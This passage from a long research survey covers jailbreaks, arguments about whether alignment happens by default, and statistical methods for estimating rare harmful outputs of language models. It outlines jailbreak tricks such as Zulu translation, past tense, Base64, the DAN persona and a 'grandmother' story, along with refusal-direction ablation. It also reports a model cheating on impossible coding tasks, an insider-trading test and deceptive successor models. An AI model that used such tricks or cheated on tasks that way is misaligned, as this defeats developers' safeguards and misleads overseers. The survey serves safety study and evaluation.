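Pope and Nora Belrose, another machine learning researcher, argued in their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" that jailbreaks "are themselves an AI control method". They were replying to people who cite jailbreaks as a sign that AI is hard to control. The essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to Steven Byrnes (2023), who criticized it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

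Pope had explained the idea in an earlier essay, using the example of a developer who trains a model never to insult anyone. A user who wants insults writes a prompt that produces them, the developer retrains the model, and the user writes a new prompt. At each stage, the model generally does what the most recent intervention was meant to make it do. Pope compared this to a game of ping-pong, where the ball reverses direction because the players hit it, not because it has an inner tendency to reverse.

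This argument is about whether people can steer a model. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, pointed out in reply to the essay that the argument doesn't establish that the developer can. The developer wanted a model that would never produce racist text on any input, but a little pressure was enough to make it do so. In Marks's view, the attacker had succeeded at alignment and the developer had failed. He blamed the developer's failure partly on habits left over from pretraining, such as continuing a text in whatever way seems plausible.

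The two positions are compatible. A jailbroken model that writes malware for a criminal is under human control, which is reassuring to someone who fears that AI systems will pursue their own goals, but the malware still harms the criminal's victims. One defender of the essay asked people to distinguish misuse from misalignment for this reason, but also named two situations in which the jailbreaker would be an AI. A model in training might find outputs that fool the automated judge scoring it, or an agent might jailbreak other models to complete a task. The ping-pong comparison fails in both cases because one of the players is a machine.

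Belrose and Pope argued that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, so control could continue up to very high levels of capability. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, accepted this if each generation can ensure that the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense. The argument fails if people can only monitor and restrict the next generation well enough to prevent disasters. In that case, all AIs smarter than humans might be deceptive, behaving well until their tasks became too hard for anyone to check. Even a strong method has to work at every step. If each handover independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 90%.

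### Good conduct as the default outcome

By late 2025, there was much more evidence about how language models behave. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso used it to argue that alignment will happen by default, though he was only "fairly convinced". The older theory predicted that stronger optimization would make models pursue things their developers never wanted. He observed that developers had applied more and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and the models had become better at doing what their developers intended. He thought this was because models learn what is good and bad from human text, and later training easily pushes them toward the good.

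Garriga-Alonso drew part of his evidence from an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A model played a stock trader whose colleagues warned it about insider trading while also pressing it for profits. It made the illegal trade. He thought the model had taken a hint, as an eager employee might. The model almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them, and nearly always did when they encouraged them. He also cited a study in which rewarding a model based on a lie detector that monitored its internal activity cut the share of lies from 25% to 5%.

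His claim about jailbreaks was narrower than his title might suggest. He thought they "confuse the model about trading off helpfulness and harmlessness" without making it evil. He expected the problem to fade as models became more capable, but FAR.AI had studied whether larger models resist attacks better, and he read the results as roughly even. He acknowledged that jailbreaks let bad people abuse models, but he didn't think the resulting harm would be very great. He was less sure of this for biological weapons than for computer security.

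Many of the objections Garriga-Alonso received did not involve attacks. One user had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned PDF, and the model invented them. When the user insisted on real quotations, it invented more. Commenters argued about whether this was lying or confusion. Garriga-Alonso tried the same file, and the model gave him a short quotation that it had not taken from the document. He said the episode changed his view slightly. Another commenter cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, released that month. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated 35% of the time, even though the prompt asked it to report such problems.

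Figures like these weaken the case for relying on average behavior more than a jailbreak does, because that case requires the average to be good, and on difficult agentic tasks it was not. A low violation rate in chat is weak evidence of good behavior on long programming jobs, where users check less of the work and training rewards the appearance of success.

Experiments give mixed evidence on how firmly training instills good behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly, and found that discussion of misaligned AI makes models less aligned. The good influence of human text therefore depends on which text developers include. Later training can also undo that influence. In an interview with Qureshi in mid-2026, the researcher Owain Evans described a model trained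 on harmless details about a person, such as his favorite soup and composer. The details matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. A thorough safety check of the training data would have found nothing wrong. The interview also covers the hopeful possibility that good behavior spreads in the same way.

Garriga-Alonso has since become more confident about existing systems. In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, his profile for the research training program MATS, he calls alignment solved for models "in the current paradigm" but says that some risk remains from future models, which may learn on their own and train their successors. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under control. The following month, David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's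 Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The Transformer article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

### When averages are provably enough

Christiano, who had argued for worst-case guarantees, also described when they are unnecessary. In 2021 he called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, all that matters is average behavior over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. A situation is not low-stakes if AI systems can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, because retraining would then come too late.

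His argument bounds the system's regret, which here means how much worse it does over a whole sequence of decisions than an aligned model of similar ability would. Suppose the system produces outputs y₁, y₂, … y_T, one at each of T steps. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system outputs y at step t and then acts as an aligned model would at every later step. Let ρ be the largest difference that a single output can make to this value. Finally, let k be the delay in training, so that by step t + k the developers have trained the system on everything up to step t. The goal is

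regret ≤ C × ρ × k × √T,

where C is a constant.

The simplest case is k = 1. Write y*ₜ for what the aligned model would output at step t. A system that was aligned throughout would achieve U₁(y*₁), and the real system achieves U_T(y_T). For every step before the last, Uₜ(yₜ) is the same as Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁), because both describe a history in which the real system acts up to step t and an aligned one takes over afterward. Adding up the shortfalls at each step therefore makes all the intermediate terms cancel:

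U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T) = the sum over t of [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)].

The total damage is a sum of losses from single outputs. Developers can train directly against each of these losses, using decisions the system has faced, without imagining difficult ones in advance. In online learning, where a learner keeps updating as new data arrive, gradient descent's regret over T decisions is known to grow no faster than √T if the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl). The average loss per decision shrinks toward zero.

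Online regret bounds of this kind hold for any sequence of inputs, including one chosen by an adversary. They limit total regret in the worst case, but any individual decision can still go badly wrong. Distribution shift therefore stops being a separate problem in a low-stakes setting, because each mistake is small and the bad period before retraining does little harm.

The bound depends heavily on the stakes. The examples here set C to 1 and measure value as a fraction of everything people care about. If one output can destroy at most a millionth of that value and retraining follows every output, a million outputs can destroy at most a thousandth of it. If retraining lags by a thousand outputs, the bound rises to 1, which no longer rules out losing everything. If one output can destroy a tenth of the value, the bound reaches 1 after only a hundred outputs, even with no delay. Because the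 delay k is counted in outputs, running more copies of a model between training rounds increases it. If a model sends a billion messages between updates, ρ must be very small for the bound to be useful.

The argument also has a mathematical gap, because the theorem requires convex losses and those of neural networks are not convex. Christiano thought something similar would hold anyway, because weaknesses in gradient descent should hurt the aligned model used for comparison as well as the real one. He knew of no experiments that clearly contradicted this and said he would revise his view if any appeared.

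A more serious difficulty is that nobody can compute U. The effects of a decision may take years to become clear, and people may not understand them even then. Christiano warned that even in a low-stakes world, an AI could cause enormous harm through thousands of small steps that nobody could evaluate. He wanted to isolate this problem of finding a good training objective, and he put off the problem of catastrophes because he didn't yet know how to define it precisely. One reader later declared the low-stakes problem mostly solved, and took this as evidence that more of the remaining AI risk scenarios involve a deceptive system that changes the world suddenly and irreversibly. Christiano's argument doesn't cover such a system, or a user who needs only one answer to build a weapon.

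### Jailbreaks as failed generalization

In *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026), Jeremy Andreoletti challenged the view that good values come easily to language models. If they did, a rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm should be among the first things models learn. The rule is simple and appears throughout human writing, and developers have spent years training models to follow it, with strong commercial reasons to succeed. Andreoletti considered only clear cases, such as requests for a nerve agent recipe. No one who rated answers during training would have marked such a recipe as good, so bad instructions from developers can't explain why jailbroken models provide one.

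People have obtained forbidden answers from language models by translating a request into Zulu or Scots Gaelic, putting it in the past tense, encoding it in Base64 or placing it inside a data file. When developers block one trick, users find another, and they jailbreak new models within a couple of days of release. Andreoletti concluded that the models probably understood the rule but learned narrow substitutes for it, which produce the right refusals only on prompts like those used in training. Researchers call this inner misalignment, meaning that a model trained to behave well has learned a different objective, and the difference appears when conditions change.

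The simplest tricks matter most here. A string of meaningless characters found by a search program reveals little about ordinary inputs, but anyone might write a sentence in the past tense. If a change that small defeats a refusal, the model has failed on a mild distribution shift, and its violation rate on ordinary English prompts was a poor predictor of its behavior. The list is still biased as evidence, because people remember and share the tricks that worked. One would need to know how many harmless-looking rewordings models resist to tell whether a model never learned a rule or learned it with a few gaps.

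Several commenters replied that being fooled is different from having bad aims. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys a planet because he believes he is playing a simulation. In one well-known jailbreak, the user asked a model to recite the recipe for napalm as their late grandmother supposedly used to at bedtime. A model that believed this would have reason to think that the user already knew the recipe and that repeating it would be kind. The commenter who gave this example said that the model is gullible, but that the trick works only because the model has absorbed some human morality.

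The reply is a good one for jailbreaks that tell a story, but it does not cover the rest. A request for sarin written in Zulu contains no false claim that would make the answer acceptable. The same commenter noted that even when there is a story, paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak makes it much less effective, so the exact wording must account for some of its effect. *HARC* (2026) examines the internals of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and finds that they represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. The paper proposes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the model has recognized the harm. If that is right, those jailbreaks work without deceiving the model about anything.

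Another reply was that a language model has no single set of values. It can simulate many characters, and developers train one of them to be a helpful and harmless assistant. A famous jailbreak tells the model to act as DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". On this view, DAN writes the harmful answer, and the assistant's values don't change.

Andreoletti accepted the description but denied that it saved the optimists' position. Alignment by default would have to mean both that developers can easily train a good persona and that this persona stays in charge when someone realistically tries to dislodge it. Jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second claim but weaker evidence against the first, since some of them work without any change of persona. The commenter agreed that the second claim was rather false, and added that long emotional conversations with a vulnerable user can also displace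 the assistant. The commenter therefore kept the claim that the assistant has good values but gave up the claim that users will always be dealing with the assistant, and safety depends on both because a developer releases the whole model.

The remaining reply is that language models might be safe enough if harmful prompts existed but were too hard to find. It came from a critic in a debate over a theorem by Wolf and colleagues about whether a suitable prompt can always bring out a rare behavior. The critic thought it didn't matter whether such a prompt exists. Every encrypted file can be opened with its password, and cryptography works because finding the password takes too much computation.

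This is the most useful standard anyone in the discussion proposed, and it doesn't require that no bad input exist. But average behavior is not enough to meet it, because a violation rate on ordinary prompts doesn't measure how hard it is to find a bad input by searching for one. The models of the time didn't meet it either. According to another participant, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator could still break new models in well under an hour.

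That cost may also be lower than it seems from attacks on a single model. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* points out that few collections of text are large enough to train a language model, so different models may share weaknesses. An attacker could then work out a prompt on a model that is cheap to run and use it on others. The same list also warns that if a system has enough power and can be made to behave erratically, it might not matter that it shares our values.

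## The case for estimating rare failures before they occur

Some researchers agree that a low violation rate hides rare failures, but they doubt that anyone can guarantee how a large language model will behave. They want developers to estimate how likely these failures are. Counting them would take far too long, so these researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of a failure from many fewer trials than it would take to see one.

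### Forecasting from near misses

A model may refuse a prompt that had a 1% chance of producing a violation, and a test that records only the refusal loses that information. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use it to forecast what a larger deployment will bring. They measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and maps a wide range of small probabilities to a short interval. It is −4.5 when p is 10⁻⁴⁰, −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%. Every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolating the score can't produce a forecast outside that range.

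Jones and colleagues then take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one, they work out the share S of test prompts that score at least as high, and they fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. For a deployment of n prompts, they find the score at which the line puts the share at 1/n:

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

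Undoing the two logarithms gives a forecast of Q(n), the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches.

For example, suppose that on the fitted line one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. That tenfold step in rarity multiplies −log p by two-thirds, and because the line is straight, each further tenfold step does the same. One prompt in 10,000 should then have at least 4.6%, and one in 100,000 at least 13%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and saw nothing much worse than 1% would expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce a violation about one time in eight.

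Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw tends toward one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that chance falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this family because of an analogy with training. The logarithm of a language model's error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and drawing more prompts in search of the highest p resembles spending more compute on optimization. The analogy is loose, so the method needs to be tested.

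The main test covered 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each, meant to draw out instructions. The researchers counted only one fixed sentence per substance as a violation, because a single pass through the model gives the exact probability of a fixed sentence. They split the prompts into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For comparison, a log-normal baseline fit a bell curve to all the scores, so typical prompts determined its forecast.

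| Result | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the highest p, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in the share of prompts above a threshold, in orders of magnitude | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error in the chance of at least one violation, in orders of magnitude | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline, a curve fitted to typical prompts, usually underestimated the risk from the worst prompt, which supports the complaint that averages obscure the worst cases. Raising the test size from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the baseline's error by only 0.08 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.68 for the line.

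The line's forecasts fell within an order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. The method provides no way to tell which forecasts those are, and Jones and colleagues say that it still lacks uncertainty estimates.

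Fixed sentences are a crude measure of harm because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and checked each answer for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because these probabilities were much higher and left less room for error. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which some deployment prompt produced the keyword half the time but no test prompt did. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant as the prompts. However, a model's choice between two listed options may not match what it would do unprompted.

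The two most important assumptions Jones and colleagues make are that test and deployment prompts come from one distribution and that attackers don't adjust their prompts to the model. Their experiment met both by design, because one model wrote every prompt for a substance from one set of instructions. They suggest that developers build test sets from past usage or a small beta test, but a real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. They also expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation, though none of their deployment sets was more than about a thousand times as large as the test set.

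### When the test set lacks a kind of failure

Even when test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, the smaller test set can miss a whole kind of prompt. A kind that makes up one prompt in 10,000 will probably be absent from a test of 1,000 prompts and almost certainly present in a deployment of 100,000. If the test misses the most dangerous kind, its ten highest scores all come from safer prompts, and the line fitted to those scores describes only the safer prompts.

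In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) distinguish this source of error from two others. The first is a bias in the fitting. The method plots the highest of 1,000 test scores as roughly a one-in-a-thousand event, but the prompt behind it is typically somewhat rarer, so the line tends to climb too fast and make the forecast too high. This may be why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. The second is curvature in the real tail, which makes the forecast too high or too low depending on which way the tail bends away from a straight line.

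*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, listed by the machine learning conference ICML, appears to be an earlier abstract of the same work. It calls the bias toward high forecasts "the safety-favorable direction". But Schwarzer and Niekum found the opposite bias on prompts from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast probability was about 60 times too small. Thousands of people wrote those prompts for their own reasons, and with such varied prompts, a small test is more likely to miss a rare kind.

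Schwarzer and Niekum also tested what happens when test and deployment prompts come from different distributions. They used jailbreak prompts from four families of templates, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They prove more generally that two distributions can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough out in the tail. A test set built from last month's traffic could therefore closely match this month's typical prompts but be useless for forecasting the worst one.

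If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on common prompts can do well. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test part and a large deployment part, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They tried this on a game in which the model must never reveal a password contained in its instructions. About three prompts in a thousand were attacks that a search program had optimized, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

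On passwords the model had not trained on, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for ordinary training to lower the risk. But both kinds also lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the accuracy of a forecast hardly matters when the risk is that small. A gentler version, which tries to change the model as little as possible, is a fairer test of the idea. It reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

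One side experiment shows that training a model to be predictable can make it more dangerous. The main method blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed that safeguard and kept one fixed split of the prompts, the forecast's squared error still fell, from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

### Sampling from a less safe model

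Forecasting starts from the elicitation probability of each test prompt. When that probability is small, measuring it by sampling answers is slow. Importance sampling is an old statistical technique in which the tester samples from a substitute model that produces violations often, then corrects for the difference between the models. The tester weights each violation by the probability that the real model would have given exactly that answer, divided by the probability that the substitute would. The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of answers sampled.

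Suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful answers.

| Answer | Chance from the real model | Chance from the unsafe model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00009 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not counted |

A hundred answers from the unsafe model will include about 30 copies of A and 20 of B. Their weights add up to 30 × 0.0003 + 20 × 0.00005 = 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, the real model's chance of a harmful answer. A hundred answers from the real model would contain no harmful ones 99% of the time.

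The technique works badly if the real model's most common failure is one the unsafe model rarely produces. Suppose there is also a harmful answer C that the real model gives once in 1,000 tries and the unsafe model once in 100,000. The true probability of harm is now 0.0011, but a hundred draws will almost certainly miss C, leaving the estimate at 0.0001 as before. If C does turn up, its weight is 100, and that single draw pushes the estimate above 1. The errors average out over a very large number of repetitions, but a tester usually runs the procedure once.

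In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adapted the technique to whole answers from language models. They first showed that testing one answer per prompt can miss many failures. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. When each model gave its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B with 0.3%. When the models gave 10,000 random answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Olmo to 18%.

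The judge's errors could account for some of that increase. If each request is sampled 10,000 times, an automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never complied. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. To measure an event this rare, the judge's error rate has to be lower than the rate of the event itself, and importance sampling does not reduce the judge's error rate.

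To build the unsafe model, they collected safe and unsafe examples, averaged the target model's internal activity over each group, and subtracted the safe average from the unsafe one. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activity as it writes makes harmful answers more likely. They then brought the altered model closer to the original, either by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. Either change keeps the weights from growing too large. They chose the settings with an automated search on a tenth of the requests.

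The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000. The reduction was greatest for the rarest behavior. In a separate test on innocent but leading questions, the method helped more with flattery than with made-up facts, which were much more common.

The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, too few to confirm the rate of anything much rarer than one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as five in a trillion for a request to the model Phi-4. The mathematics applies to such cases only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original.

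Angell and colleagues also found that an estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the risk of another. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to get around the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A developer therefore needs estimates for many wordings. Using 30% of the rewordings, the researchers predicted fairly well how likely the worst of the remaining 70% was to exceed various levels of risk. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question had versions in both parts, and the test mostly covered new wordings of questions already used to make the predictions.

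In May 2026, two researchers proposed mixing a safe and an unsafe model gradually. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. They blended the logits of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a copy from which someone had removed the internal direction that drives refusals:

blended logits = α × (original logits) + (1 − α) × (altered logits).

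At α = 0 the blend is the altered model, which usually complies with harmful requests, and at α = 1 it is the original. When the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as α rose. The researchers therefore measured the rate in blends that still complied often enough to observe, then extended the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

They tested this on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The model would refuse some of these 100,000 times in a row but not others, and each method had to tell the two groups apart. Blending matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and beat importance sampling. However, a method can score well on this test by ranking requests correctly, even if its probabilities are wrong. The version of importance sampling tested also drew answers directly from the altered copy,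 without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues had found useful.

As in the example with answer C, blending can give a wrong estimate when the two models fail differently. One commenter imagined a model that calls a user a numbskull once in a million conversations and a buffoon once in 100,000, while its altered copy says "numbskull" all the time and "buffoon" almost never. As the blend moves toward the original, nearly all its insults are "numbskull", so extending the straight line gives an estimated insult rate of one in a million, when the true rate is about ten times higher. The straight-line pattern was observed in one small model and its altered copy, and no theory explains it.

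### Rare prompts and closed models

Steering and blending require access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) only need to send prompts and read the answers. They always take the model's most likely token, so each prompt has one fixed answer and all the randomness comes from the prompt.

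The RARETRAP method first creates a distribution over prompts. It draws a short list of random numbers from a bell curve and turns the list into a string of tokens, using a second, open model's representation of its vocabulary. Similar lists tend to give similar prompts. The method then reaches rare behavior in stages. It tests a batch of prompts, keeps the fraction that produce the most severe behavior, and makes small random changes to their lists to get a new batch that is at least as severe. It repeats this until some prompts cross the target severity.

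The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each stage and the fraction of the final batch that crosses the target. If each stage keeps the worst 10%, and after three stages 20% of the batch crosses the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Each factor is large enough to measure with a small batch, even though the product is small. Red-teaming programs also move toward worse and worse prompts, but they don't track how unlikely those prompts were to begin with.

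Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for extremely long answers and, in the open models, for endless repetition, both of which waste computing power. Every model did at least one of these, and as few as 200 test prompts were enough for an estimate. The estimated probabilities varied greatly depending on which open model supplied the prompt distribution. The researchers call them controlled reference measures and warn against treating them as the frequency of the behavior in deployment. The test prompts are strings of tokens that a program picked by their position in another model's vocabulary, and few users type such strings. The probabilities are still useful for comparing models on identical terms.

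### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

Importance sampling has to draw some violations before it can reweight them, and for some systems nobody can find any. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Finding an input that yields a particular code is computationally infeasible. But if we treat the output as random, we can easily estimate that a random input has a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of yielding that code. The center hopes to reason about neural networks in a similar way.

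Two of its researchers, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, compared the approaches on a deliberately simple problem. They estimated how often a random input would make language models with one, two and four layers choose a particular next token. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words. For each distribution, they used a huge number of samples to find 256 target tokens with true frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computing power as 65,000 runs of the model, so direct sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

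One of the two importance sampling methods identifies input tokens that tend to push the model toward the target output and samples them more often, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, guided by the same kind of calculation that the GCG attack uses to find jailbreaks. Both methods resemble red-teaming because they search for inputs that produce the target output.

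The alternative, activation extrapolation, needs no such input. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's final internal state on n random inputs and split each state into two parts that were uncorrelated across the inputs. They assumed the parts were independent and paired every first part with every second part. Ten thousand real states give a hundred million artificial ones, and some of those may lead to the target token even if none of the real ones did. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit.

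Both kinds of importance sampling beat the recombined states, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than always giving the same answer. So when a search can find examples of the failure, searching for them works better than modeling the network's internals, at least with these models. The problem was also easier than real ones, because the tokens in each input were independent of one another and a developer worried about a single output token could block it.

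The Alignment Research Center's essay on tail risk set out the broader aim of estimating the probability of a catastrophe without having seen one. Suppose a catastrophe detector, a procedure that decides whether a proposed action counts as a catastrophe, flags an action only if it is too extreme in 20 specific ways at once. For each of the 20, researchers might find a feature inside the model that causes it. If each feature is active on one input in 100 and the features are independent, they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe as (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single kind of prompt turned on all 20 features, the true probability could be as high as 1%, so a reliable estimate requires knowing how the features are connected.

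The essay's main proposal for doing this systematically is to model the network one layer at a time, without running any inputs through it. The method starts with a description of the input distribution, works out approximately how the first layer's activity will vary, uses that result to describe the second layer, and continues to the final outputs, which include the detector's verdict. In the simplest version, the description of each layer consists of the average activity of each unit and how each pair of units varies together.

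The center itself considers this framework fundamentally flawed, partly because a layer-by-layer description doesn't preserve how the network computed its values. For example, a network's first layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer might compute the same function again and check that the answers agree. They always do, but a method that can't analyze the function treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

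The other flaw arises whether or not the description includes patterns of activity that no input could cause. If it does, a network that checks its own consistency will make the estimates meaningless. If it doesn't, the method can't report a risk without in effect having found a bad input. Suppose a function has a 50% chance of never returning "yes" and a 50% chance of returning it on exactly one of N inputs, and nobody can tell which. A sensible estimate of the frequency of "yes" is 1/(2N), but a method limited to patterns that some input causes will almost always have to give zero.

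When the center published the essay, it admitted that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in any experiment, and Wu and Hilton later found the same in their comparison. The center also doesn't know how to build a good enough catastrophe detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine each action, with extra time and the ability to run its own checks, but a stronger model might propose harmful actions that the weaker one could not recognize.

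In 2025 the center narrowed its aim to beating random sampling, starting with the simplest networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for plain layered networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method also works layer by layer, but it can track relationships among three or four units at a time, not just pairs. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, sampling needs more computation to reach comparable accuracy, by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, their method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

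The method's advantage over sampling was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often one of the network's internal values would exceed a high threshold. With about the computation needed for 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities near two in a million with an error below 30%. With the same computation, sampling was less accurate than guessing zero. Their method remained more accurate than sampling down to probabilities nearly a hundred times smaller.

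The result applies to networks with random weights and doesn't yet extend to trained networks. Training creates the kind of complicated relationship among many units that the method leaves out. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only before training starts. Estimation is also harder for deeper networks, and in one test with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the work to a proof by induction in which the researchers have completed part of the base case and expect the inductive step to be much harder.

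Ordinary training corrects only behavior that occurs during training, so a disastrous event that never comes up has no effect on the model. If developers could calculate the probability of that event from the weights, they could train the model to lower it without ever causing the event, which they can't do by sampling. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's returning executive director puts the chance that the center will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. The director also concedes that, without running the model and counting, nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve simple, randomly generated mathematics problems.

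Even with a perfect estimator, someone would have to choose the distribution of inputs. The center suggests treating a red team as a distribution. If the team finds no catastrophic prompt, developers could still try to estimate how likely its process for writing prompts was to produce one. They could also add random noise to ordinary prompts to cover more possibilities. At the extreme, a distribution that makes every possible input equally likely includes any catastrophic prompt that exists. But nearly all of its inputs will be gibberish, and the catastrophic ones may look nothing like those that people will actually send.

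## What a low average rate implies mathematically about chosen inputs

A violation rate applies only to the distribution D that supplied the prompts, however it was estimated. For any model, one inequality relates a low rate on D, such as one in a billion, to the risk from a prompt chosen to cause a violation, but it stops being useful after a modest amount of selection. Any stronger conclusion, reassuring or alarming, requires assumptions about the model or its inputs.

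### What a test on ordinary prompts covers

Suppose a developer samples n prompts from D, takes one answer to each, and finds that a share s of them are violations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate r satisfies

r ≤ s + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With a million prompts and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.12 percentage points. Learning theorists call results of this type generalization bounds. The proof works because the average of many independent samples settles near the mean of their distribution. A prompt x affects that mean only through D(x)p(x), its frequency multiplied by its elicitation probability. If D(x) is 10⁻⁴⁰, changing p(x) from 0 to 1 would not noticeably change r or the result of any feasible test. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) notes that the standard analysis of generalization assumes that training and test points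 come from the same distribution.

A failed search can't prove safety either, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) uses logic to explain why. Safety is a claim about every input and every number of steps, which logicians call a Π₁ statement. No number of finite runs can prove such a claim, though a single one can refute it.

### How far the average carries over

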